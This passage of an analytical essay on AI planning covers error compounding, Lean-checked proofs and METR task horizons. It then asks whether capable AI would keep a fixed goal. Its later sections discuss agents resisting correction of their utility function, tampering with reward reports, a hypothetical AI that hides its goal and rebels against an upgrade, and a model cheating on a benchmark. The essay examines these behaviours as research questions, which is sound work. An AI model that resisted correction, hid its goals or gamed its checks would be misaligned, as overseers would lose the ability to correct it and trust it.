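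This is roughly what Pollock recommends. People make sketchy plans and fill in the details as they learn more. Someone can decide to fly to Los Angeles before looking up any flights, or set off for the kitchen without working out where to put each foot. People consider only the exceptions they think likely and the consequences they care about, and they ask further questions as these come up in planning. They therefore have to alternate between planning, finding things out and acting.

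In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought the problem was more fundamental. They traced early AI to a tradition, from Plato through Descartes and Leibniz, in which understanding a subject means having a theory of it, built from elements that mean the same in every context. They argued that everyday thinking presupposes a background of common sense, and that taking account of this background may require recognising patterns. If they were right, adding more facts to the planner's table would never be enough, because much of what people know does not exist as a list of separate facts.

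Similar doubts led the roboticist Rodney Brooks to robots with no central model of the world and no overall plan, which he described in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). One layer of control kept the robot from hitting things, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Such a robot does not have to deduce whether a door is still open, because it can look. The approach works well for a door in view, but a traveller cannot use it to decide whether to take the early bus to catch a train three hours later.

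Language models have weakened part of this critique. They learned a great deal of common sense from text, without anyone writing it out as rules, through a kind of pattern learning that fits the views of Dreyfus and Dreyfus. They can still rely on outdated information. For example, a model that last checked a file an hour ago may miss a colleague's later changes.

None of these remedies changes the goal. A traveller who replans after missing a bus still wants to reach the same city. Pollock even thought the emphasis on learning agents was a red herring, since an agent could acquire the same knowledge by reasoning from what it perceives. Learned systems have since advanced much further than hand-built reasoners, which suggests he underestimated learning. But a failed plan is a reason to revise beliefs and plans, and it would take a further argument to show that the machine should also choose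 its own goals.

### How errors multiply

If each step of a plan works with probability 1 − e, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With steps that are 99% reliable, a plan of a hundred steps succeeds only 37% of the time. If the system catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%.

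| Number of steps | No errors repaired | Nine errors in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Repairing nine in ten errors allows a chain of deduction to be ten times as long with the same reliability. Reliability still falls as the chain gets longer, because the remaining errors add up.

The 37% figure depends on the assumption that errors are independent. If the errors all have one cause, such as a misprinted recipe, they may occur together or not at all, and the hundred-step plan could then work as much as 99% of the time. If they never occur together, so that every failed attempt has exactly one bad step, the plan could fail every time. We can't work out where a real plan falls between these extremes from the reliability of each step alone.

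A conclusion is also more reliable when several claims each support it independently than when it requires all of them to be true. Suppose that getting a cake requires the bus to run, the shop to be open, the shop to have flour, the bank card to work and the oven to heat up, and that each is 80% likely. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Now suppose instead that five people each say whether the shop is open, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority will be right 94% of the time, because only three of the five people need to be right. This too depends on independence. If all five people looked at the same website, asking five is no better than asking one.

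Frequent checking can greatly reduce the work needed to complete a long chain of steps. In a task of 500 steps, each 99% reliable, a system with a perfect test that works only on the finished product will need about 152 complete attempts on average, or 76,000 steps, to get one that passes. If the test works after every step, the system can redo each bad step at once and will need about 505 steps on average. This calculation assumes that the system can undo a bad step, which is possible with a line of code but not with salt mixed into batter. It also assumes that correct steps lead towards the goal, which is not always true.

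### LeCun's argument about language models

The neural network researcher Yann LeCun has applied this arithmetic to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each on the text so far. If each token has a chance e of making the answer permanently wrong, an answer of T tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ᵀ, which shrinks exponentially as answers get longer.

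Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a short analysis from Stanford, calculates how fast errors would compound. At an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens, or every few sentences. At 0.1%, it halves about every 700 tokens. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the three assumptions behind it: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one.

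The last assumption is the least plausible. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can make an arithmetic error and correct it two lines later, so a longer text can make a correct answer more likely. Many errors are also harmless, because there are usually many acceptable ways to write a sentence or a program.

Miranda's alternative has two states, on course and off course, and allows some chance of getting back on course. Suppose the chance of going off course is 1% at each step and the chance of returning is 20%. In the long run, 0.20 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 95%, of steps are on course, whether the answer has a thousand steps or a million. If returning is impossible, the chance of still being on course falls towards zero as the answer gets longer. Miranda proposes fitting both models to data on how success varies with length, but reports no results, so the analysis doesn't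 show which fits better.

LeCun's side can reasonably reply that a model has to learn how to recover from mistakes. Published work seldom includes the author's mistakes and corrections. A model trained only to imitate such text may therefore make a mistake that leads to a situation unlike anything in its training, where further mistakes are more likely. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because the model trains on its own attempts, including the mistakes. LeCun's argument therefore has some force against pure imitation, but much less as a case against every system that writes one token at a time.

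LeCun puts more weight on the lack of search. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, he says that solving a new problem takes one component to propose solutions and another to check them, and that a pure language model has only the first. He accepts that some newer systems generate many candidates and pick the best, but calls this a very primitive form of search. He also notes that programs and mathematical proofs can be run and checked. He instead wants a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a proposed action, so that the machine can search for actions that reach its target. This would be a learned version of the table that a person wrote for the cake planner. If the learned table is wrong, the plan will fail for the same reason as before.

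### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the best place to test whether a machine can sustain a long deduction, because a computer can check every step. In Lean, a programming language designed for such checking, an author writes the theorem and its proof precisely enough for software to test each inference against the rules of logic. If any step does not follow, Lean rejects the proof. The check depends only on what is written, so it works even if the author is a careless student or an unreliable AI system.

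In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture implies that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. The models generated the final proof on 18 October, and a Lean version passed the check the next day.

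This differs from February, when OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review. With a Lean proof, experts can trust a result before they understand it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes learning that OpenAI's system had proved a theorem he left open in 2016, when he proved only a weaker version. He presumed the proof was right because a Lean version reportedly existed, but expected to need time to digest it.

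The length of a proof is still a reason for caution when outsiders cannot check the steps. OpenAI has a 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company is withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

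A Lean check also doesn't establish that the theorem in the code is the one people think it is. Zvi made this point about an earlier batch of ten results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, while adding that they looked good so far. A related mismatch later turned up in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper, so anyone who relied on the paper to explain the checked proof would have been reading a different argument. Hansen believes that the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

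The same result illustrates that a proof checker such as Lean can guarantee what follows from the equations, but only observation can show where they apply. Scientific American explains that, according to the proof, the equations occasionally "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some points, which cannot happen in nature. An engineer who deduced from this that water in a pipe could reach infinite speed would make no logical mistake but would still be wrong, because the equations stop describing real water at that point.

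### Tasks that would take a person hours

Most work falls somewhere between a Lean proof and feeding a cat. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) defines an AI model's time horizon as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate this, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has the model attempt the same tasks. Task length is the time people take, and the model may need much less.

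METR also publishes a stricter version, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) reports that it rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Even a four-hour task involves many thousands of tokens. If 1% of tokens, or even 0.1%, did irreparable damage, success would be practically impossible. Agents succeed partly because they can run their code, read the error message and try again.

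Even so, failing one time in five is a lot. If failures struck at a constant rate, a 4-hour horizon at 80% success would shrink to about 11 minutes at 99%. (METR fits a different curve, so this figure is only illustrative.) *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that changing how the human times were estimated altered the speed of improvement by less than 10%. But if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 4-hour horizon anywhere from just under 2 hours to about 9.

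A bigger question is how far the results apply to ordinary work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they show almost nothing about it, and quotes METR's own 2025 list of ways in which its tasks were unrealistic. A computer could score all of them, none involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalised mistakes. Almost all of these features make errors easier to find or fix. Witkin goes too far, since the ability to finish several hours of programming is useful in itself, but the tasks do tend to provide the conditions in which long chains hold.

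Data from inside AI companies support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded on 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam calculates that at 80% success the horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, less than a thirtieth of what the benchmarks imply. Some of this gap arises because the measurements time different people. METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the company's code may finish the same job up to ten times faster, so the job counts as shorter.

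OpenAI's figures also allow a rough test of the compounding formula. The second group of tasks is about twice as long as the first, so if errors compounded, its success rate should be about the square of the first group's 46%, or 21%. The reported rate is 35%. The March figures are 23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones, where the formula predicts 5%. Success therefore falls with length more slowly than LeCun's argument implies. Recovery from errors would explain this, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks, because the easy ones would keep the average up at every length even if errors compounded within each task.

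Undetected mistakes remain a problem in this kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that assignments that look finished can contain errors that take people substantial effort to correct. An agent that does not notice a mistake will build on it, and the later steps can be useless even if the reasoning in them is sound.

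Models do worst on tasks that can't be checked automatically. METR's update included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's summary, models were asked to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

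Sometimes the goal changes during the work. A client who asks for a faster website may decide, after seeing the first version, that they needed a simpler one instead. An agent that checked every line of its code against the original request would have missed this.

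## Would a capable system keep one fixed goal?

An agent that sticks to a client's first request after the client has changed their mind is a nuisance. The paperclip maximiser is a catastrophe because it sticks to its goal forever, whatever it learns and whoever objects. Many writers on AI risk expect any sufficiently capable system to end up like this, even if nobody designed it that way. Their argument has three premises:

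1. Inconsistent choices waste resources, so a capable system will come to choose as if it were maximising a single utility function.
2. A system with a final goal will resist changes to that goal, because afterwards it would stop working towards it.
3. A system whose goals conflict or keep changing has a reason to settle on one goal, which it will then protect.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) defended the first two premises. He expected self-improving systems to express their goals as utility functions, and he expected almost all of them to protect those functions from modification. The third premise explains how a system could arrive at a fixed goal without starting with one.

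### Inconsistent choices

Suppose a shopper prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one they like better. A trader offers an orange for the shopper's banana, then an apple for the orange, then a banana for the apple. After three swaps the shopper has a banana again and is 3 cents poorer, and the trader can start over. Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson defines it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) as a case where someone pays for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what decisions they would face.

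The link to utility functions comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They considered an agent choosing between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes can depend on chance. They proved that the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them |
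| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z |
| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and likewise at other odds |
| Continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse |

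Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that this theorem has nothing to do with losing money. It describes agents that meet its conditions, and showing that a capable machine would meet them takes a separate argument. Gustafsson offers such arguments, but those for the last three conditions rely on the first, completeness, so they fail if a capable machine need not meet it.

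An agent can have incomplete preferences even if it always picks something when it has to choose. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but for many people it wouldn't. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the function would assign a number to each option. Unequal numbers would mean the person preferred one, and if the numbers were equal, the extra dollar would break the tie.

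A gap can cost money. The person might give up the egg and the dollar for the album, and then give up the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up a dollar worse off. They can avoid this by following a rule: never take something worse than an option they have already turned down. Since they gave up the egg with the dollar, they refuse the egg without it and keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule blocks every money pump used to argue for completeness. The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backward from them.

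The rule does make the agent behave a little more like one with a complete ranking, since it now refuses a swap it could otherwise have made. It is unclear how far this effect would go over a long series of choices. Still, the threat of losses alone isn't enough to make an agent follow a utility function.

In practice, maximising also takes too much computing. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview written for mathematicians, calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical theory. An agent choosing among ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences to compare. Real systems have to take shortcuts, so one that tries to make its preferences consistent may not succeed.

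Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a system whose preferences remain just as circular after it tries to fix them. The system prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it sets the two equal. It still prefers apples to bananas, but now prefers bananas to oranges, is indifferent between oranges and pears, and still prefers pears to apples. Grace suspects that most such repairs would help, but notes that nobody has shown where a long series of them leads.

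The first premise also doesn't imply permanence, because the four conditions apply to an agent's preferences at one time. A person could have consistent preferences on Monday and different, equally consistent ones on Tuesday. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which computes utilities from preferences elicited from language models, therefore addresses only half the question. Good agreement with a utility function would mean that a model's choices were consistent when the researchers asked, but they would have to repeat the measurements to find out whether the function stays the same.

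### Gandhi and the pill

The usual argument that a capable system would keep its goal is a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* explains that he refuses because he expects that taking it would lead him to murder people, and he judges that outcome by his current values. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become a stamp collector, because a stamp collector would make fewer paperclips.

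In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this claim and found that it holds only for one kind of agent. They describe a machine that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility function returns a value between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on how the game is going. A bug lets the machine type a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

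Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so a steady utility of 1 per step is worth 10 in total. The machine expects to average 0.5 per step if it keeps playing properly, which is worth 5. If it changes its goal, it will play carelessly and average 0.1 as measured by its original goal, which is worth 1.

| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
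|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will go on acting as now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how the change will affect its actions | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal at once. The ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping its goal and changing it, so it may change it by accident. Only the realistic agent behaves like Gandhi. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original utility function. It may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

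So intelligence alone does not produce goal preservation. The agent must also judge the future by its present goal, which is a feature of its design. Everitt and colleagues warn that designs based on reinforcement learning may turn out hedonistic. They also note that a realistic agent has drawbacks. If its designers got the utility function wrong, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the machine learns what people value, it will want to switch the learning off. (Assistance games are meant to avoid this, because the machine updates only its estimate of people's preferences.)

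Some philosophers deny that a rational agent must protect its goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to pursue any goal it has at the time. For example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints on the first day without pressing the button, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished. On this view she was never irrational, because she worked toward the goal while she had it and stopped only once she no longer wanted a blue wall.

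A critic in the online debate about the paper replies that Marian went wrong when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted a blue wall then, and she knew she would get one only if she kept the goal. Southan answers that a failure counts against her only if it happens while she has the goal.

The dispute depends on what it means to have a goal. Another participant in the debate distinguishes an agent that ranks whole futures by its present values from one that scores each moment by whatever values it has at that moment. The first agent will press the button, while the second has no reason to and would even welcome a goal that is easier to satisfy, like the hedonistic chess player. Southan says the paper argues only that rationality allows machines to abandon their goals, not that they will. That seems right, but it offers little reassurance about a machine that plans by its present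 goal, and developers will probably build such machines because that kind of planning is useful.

Even a realistic agent sometimes has reason to change its goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that alters its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to make deals with it. An agent with several final goals is also harder to predict than an agent with one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point about self-preservation, since staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals but be bad for its goals as a whole. The same reasoning applies to keeping a goal, so a machine that wants both to make paperclips and to do as its owner asks may let the owner remove the paperclip goal.

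People would refuse a pill that made them want to murder, but they go to university, move abroad and have children knowing that these things may change what they care about. The pill is an unusually easy case because Gandhi's present values condemn the killing it would lead him to do.

### Where would the fixed goal come from?

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), describes the structure that the second premise assumes. The system has one final goal and an outermost process that pursues it by deciding which of the system's abilities to use. Nothing that happens inside the system can change the goal. nostalgebraist calls this process a wrapper because it surrounds the abilities without supplying any of them. For example, the goal of maximising paperclips includes no information about how to win at chess, so a machine with that goal needs separate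 chess skills to play well.

A system that already has a wrapper will try to keep it, but this doesn't explain how a system gets one. Humans became far more capable than other apes without a wrapper. They plan across many areas of life, and their goals still change over time, often with their approval. nostalgebraist asks why a capable machine couldn't be the same.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied with the story of Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. Once human Alice is able to, she will chain the werewolf up, cure herself or otherwise make sure that her own goals are the ones pursued. Alternatively, the two could agree on a compromise and become a single agent that pursues it. Both would do better that way than if they kept undoing each other's work. On this account,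 goals start out unstable, and either self-modification or training makes them more stable, because a system that consistently pursues the same goals gets more done.

The story answers part of the objection, since Alice has no wrapper at the start and still has a reason to build one. But it depends on a sharp conflict between goals that keep coming back. Someone who wants to be a musician at 20 and a teacher at 40 wastes some piano lessons, but neither self has much reason to restrain the other. The agent must also be able to foresee the conflict and change itself, and a settlement must do less damage to its goals than the conflict would. Alice might also settle for a timetable that lets the werewolf roam a fenced wood one night a month, which would end the waste while her goals kept alternating.

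*In defense of wrapper-minds* argues that the pressure towards one fixed goal comes from training, not from the agent itself. If developers select a system for good performance in a wide enough range of environments, any goal other than the one they reward will at some point distract it and lower its score. Enough variety should therefore produce a system that pursues only the rewarded goal. A commenter pointed out that a clever system with a somewhat different goal could score just as well by recognising what the selection process rewards, so training would not select against it. That system would still have one fixed goal, though not the one developers rewarded. A more basic doubt is whether real training is varied and thorough enough to remove every habit that works only in some situations.

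Recent test results suggest that a capable system would not keep one fixed goal. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated more on some CheatBench tasks than on others, as we would expect if its inclinations depended on the setting. A single fixed goal could also produce this pattern if cheating served that goal only in some settings, so the result is at most weak evidence.

### Goals that depend on the situation

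Another response to nostalgebraist is that a learning system may have a distribution over possible goals rather than discrete ones. On this view, which goals influence its behaviour depends strongly on the situation, and the distribution changes as the system meets new situations. Suppose someone has learned not to steal and to be kind, and now has to choose a charity. These values give little guidance, so the person tries a new one, perhaps utilitarianism, which recommends whatever does the most good overall. But utilitarianism also applies to old situations, and might approve of stealing from the rich to fund the charity. The person can then limit the new value to choosing charities, adjust it until it forbids theft, or reject it.

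If this is right, a machine's values could partly overlap with people's, and a small difference need not ruin everything. The view conflicts only partly with the third premise, since its proponent accepts that sufficiently rational parts of a system should eventually agree on a joint policy, which would make the whole system act as though it had a utility function. The remaining disagreement is about how soon this happens and how much of the original variety survives.

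*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function, and that obsession with a single goal would confine an AI to a very small niche. The first claim is plausible, but the second overlooks the difference between final goals and subgoals. A machine whose only final goal was to make paperclips could still take up chess, chemistry or diplomacy whenever that helped it make more.

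The blogger titotal argues that the way companies develop AI will eliminate "fanatical maximisers", systems that pursue one fixed goal without limit. Suppose an AI called Fred is a fanatical maximiser and another called Charlie isn't. A shop asks each of them for the best colour for its front. Charlie researches for a few days and recommends light green. Fred runs simulations for a year and finds a shade that is 2% more appealing, but by then the customer has gone elsewhere. Then the owner of a paint factory decides to switch from red paint to blue and upgrade the AI to match. Charlie accepts the upgrade and gets more computing power. Fred, whose only goal is red paint, has to rebel straight away, and the owner deletes him. Extreme behaviour works only for a system strong enough to defeat everyone, and every weaker system that tries it gets removed.

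The argument assumes that AI improves gradually and that taking over the world is hard. Its weak point is that developers can remove only the behaviour they notice. titotal accepts that small, hidden harms might survive. A patient Fred could also hide his goal, but he would have to do the factory's work while plotting, and he could not keep waiting if an upgrade was about to erase it.

Grace ranks systems roughly by how closely they resemble utility maximisers. A simple thermostat is at one end, and a cleverer one that also opens windows is further along. A system at the far end would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without fully maximising it. Every physical system with goals, including every person, is a pseudo-agent, because real maximisation takes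 too much computing.

Weak pseudo-agents maximise even less than people do. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house using a huge number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It reliably tidies the house but doesn't look for new ways to do so. It also has no pressure to become more consistent, because none of its rules leads it to consider changing itself, including through a bargain like werewolf Alice's.

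Whether companies will build such systems depends partly on demand. Customers want machines that work out how to reach an objective without constant instructions, which favours strong goal pursuit. But they also dislike nasty surprises, and Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to settle somewhere in between. Since she wrote, developers have moved towards stronger goal pursuit and now sell agents that pursue a task for hours. Users still set the task, though, and the agent normally stops when the work is done, so its goal is far narrower than one that covers the whole future.

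### Loosemore's contradiction

These critics doubt that a capable machine would acquire a rigid goal. Richard Loosemore argued that a superintelligent machine with such a goal would be logically incoherent. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) takes its title from a machine that is told to maximise human happiness and puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. In a variant published by MIRI, the machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore found it odd to call such a machine intelligent, since most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed the same thing.

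An earlier exchange between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had written about superintelligent machines, raised the same issue. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if such a machine took its goal from a neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. He suggested that the network might also accept a tiny molecular picture of a smiley face, in which case the machine would fill the galaxy with these pictures. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was assuming a machine smart enough to control the galaxy but not smart enough to tell a smiley from a human face.

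Yudkowsky answered that even a million training examples might not exclude every molecular smiley the machine could invent, and that if they did, the machine would fill the galaxy with smiling human faces instead. He thought his critics were imagining a ghost in the machine that reads the machine's code and overrules anything unreasonable.

Loosemore argued that no ghost was needed, because the programmers could add code that checks the machine's plans against what they say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why it would do that before checking whether they approved. That depends on how the programmers write the check. A rule that the machine may act only after they approve would forbid rewiring them first, but if the machine is told to increase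 their satisfaction, rewiring them may be the quickest way to do it.

Loosemore traced these stories to a design he called canonical logical AI. Such a system stores knowledge in symbols that each stand for something in the world, combines them into statements with degrees of truth, and derives new statements by fixed rules. Much like the cake planner, it has goal statements and breaks them into subgoals, but it also has a utility function for ranking states of the world.

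Loosemore claimed that the stories also assume a "doctrine of logical infallibility". A system that follows this doctrine may reach uncertain conclusions, such as "90% likely", but it never checks the reasoning behind them for errors. He later gave the example of a robot gardener whose goal is to pick strawberries. Its planner concludes that it should use a flamethrower. The robot can predict that the strawberries will be burnt to charcoal, and the people in the kitchen are protesting, but it goes ahead because that was its planner's conclusion.

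His alternative, swarm relaxation, has no central planner. Many simple units each adjust their state to satisfy weak constraints linking them to other units, and the state they settle into is the system's decision. As a rough illustration, the dopamine drip might gain 5 points for pleasure but lose 3 because people object, 3 because the programmers have said no and 2 because it ends everything else people do. The total is −3, so the system rejects the idea. Loosemore noted that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical type, while about seven billion of the swarm type, humans, already existed.

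The argument against the nanny can be set out as follows:

1. A superintelligent machine understands the world and its own design very well.
2. It therefore knows that its reasoning can go wrong, including the reasoning that turns its goal into a plan.
3. Its makers tell it that the dopamine drip is not what they meant, and everything it knows about people confirms this.
4. So it has overwhelming evidence that the plan is the result of an error in its reasoning.
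5. It carries out the plan anyway, because its design treats its conclusions as beyond doubt.
6. A machine that knows it is fallible and acts as though it were infallible contradicts itself.
7. A superintelligent machine would not tolerate this contradiction, and would redesign itself to take account of as many constraints as possible.

Loosemore concluded that even a badly designed machine of this kind would make itself safe.

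### Knowing what people meant

Yudkowsky and Bensinger reply that the machine may understand exactly what its makers meant but have no reason to act on it. Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, but they use contraception without feeling they have made a mistake.

This reply targets the fourth premise, where two kinds of error are conflated. The robot gardener makes a factual error. It wants strawberries that people can eat, but its plan will produce charcoal, so the plan fails by the robot's own standard. Protests from people in the kitchen are evidence of this, and a capable machine would take them seriously. Loosemore is right that a superintelligence could hardly make this mistake.

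The nanny may have made no such error. If its utility function measures dopamine, the drip does exactly what the function rewards. The protests show that the programmers wrote down the wrong goal, not that the machine reasoned badly from it. The machine can accept every fact in the third premise, as well as its own fallibility, and still connect the drip. Because it doesn't rely on a doctrine of infallibility, the contradiction in the sixth premise disappears.

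The fourth premise holds for a different design, in which the machine's goal is to do what the words "make people happy" mean, and it uses everything it knows to interpret them. The programmers' protests would then be evidence that it had misread its goal. Loosemore seems to have had something like this design in mind, whereas his opponents were discussing a machine whose goal is a fixed measure. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), which Loosemore attacks, explicitly assumes a utility function that encodes the value of states of affairs.

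The same distinction largely settles the dispute over smiling faces. Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a face. But if its goal depends on an older network's output, it can recognise that the network is mistaken and still try to increase that output. Grace's better reason for optimism is that modern networks learn such concepts well. Programs that generate pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose. But because of Goodhart's law, a maximiser would test the learned concepts harder than picture generation does.

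The seventh premise is also doubtful, because a conflict between knowledge and behaviour can persist. Someone who knows that lifts are safe may still take the stairs for years. If the nanny did redesign itself, it would need a standard for judging improvements. A realistic agent, as Everitt and colleagues describe it, would use its present goal, so it would repair its faulty reasoning and keep the dopamine.

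A swarm design doesn't guarantee good values either, because the weights can be wrong. If pleasure counted for 9 points in the example above, the drip would win. Today's language models are much closer to Loosemore's swarm than to his logical machine, since they consist of huge numbers of simple units whose individual meanings are mostly obscure. They take far more context into account than the cake planner could, but they still game specifications.

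## Learning subgoals

A capable machine needs subgoals to reach a final goal, whether or not it would keep the same one. The cake planner relied on a hand-written table for its subgoals, and hierarchical reinforcement learning is meant to remove the need for such a table. A higher level sets subgoals, a lower level learns to reach them, and in the more ambitious systems the higher level also learns which subgoals to set.

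### Why splitting a task helps

Suppose a robot can choose from four actions at each step and its goal is 100 steps away. A blind search would have to cover 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, a number with 61 digits. If someone marks nine landmarks along the route, ten steps apart, the robot can search each of the ten stretches separately. Each stretch has 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million, for a total of about ten million.

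The saving depends on good landmarks. One landmark in a dead end ruins the route, however well the robot searches between landmarks. With eight candidates for each of the nine landmarks, there are 8⁹, or about 134 million, possible chains. That is still far fewer than 4¹⁰⁰, but the robot now needs a way to tell which chains are promising.

Subgoals also help a robot that learns by trial and error. If it picks a new random direction at every step, after 100 steps it will typically be about 10 steps from where it started. If it picks a new direction only every ten steps, it will typically be about 32 steps away, which makes it more likely to find a distant reward.

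*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists two further benefits for learning. An agent can trace a result back to a few large decisions instead of thousands of small ones, and it can reuse a skill in a new task. The survey also describes drawbacks. A ready-made skill for opening doors saves a robot from learning the motor control again, but may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. An agent that chooses every basic action can in principle find the best behaviour, while one restricted to a fixed set of skills may be unable to. Splitting a task in a way that suits it badly can even make learning slower than not splitting it at all.

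### Options

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh proposed a general way to describe such skills, which they called options. An option has a start condition, a policy and a stopping condition. For example, "leave the room" can start anywhere in the room, its policy moves the agent toward the door, and the option stops when the agent reaches the doorway. The upper level picks an option, the lower level follows it until it stops, and then the upper level picks again.

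The upper level learns by treating each option as if it were a single action. It keeps an estimate Q(s, o) of the return from starting option o in state s, and corrects the estimate each time the option stops:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[R + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

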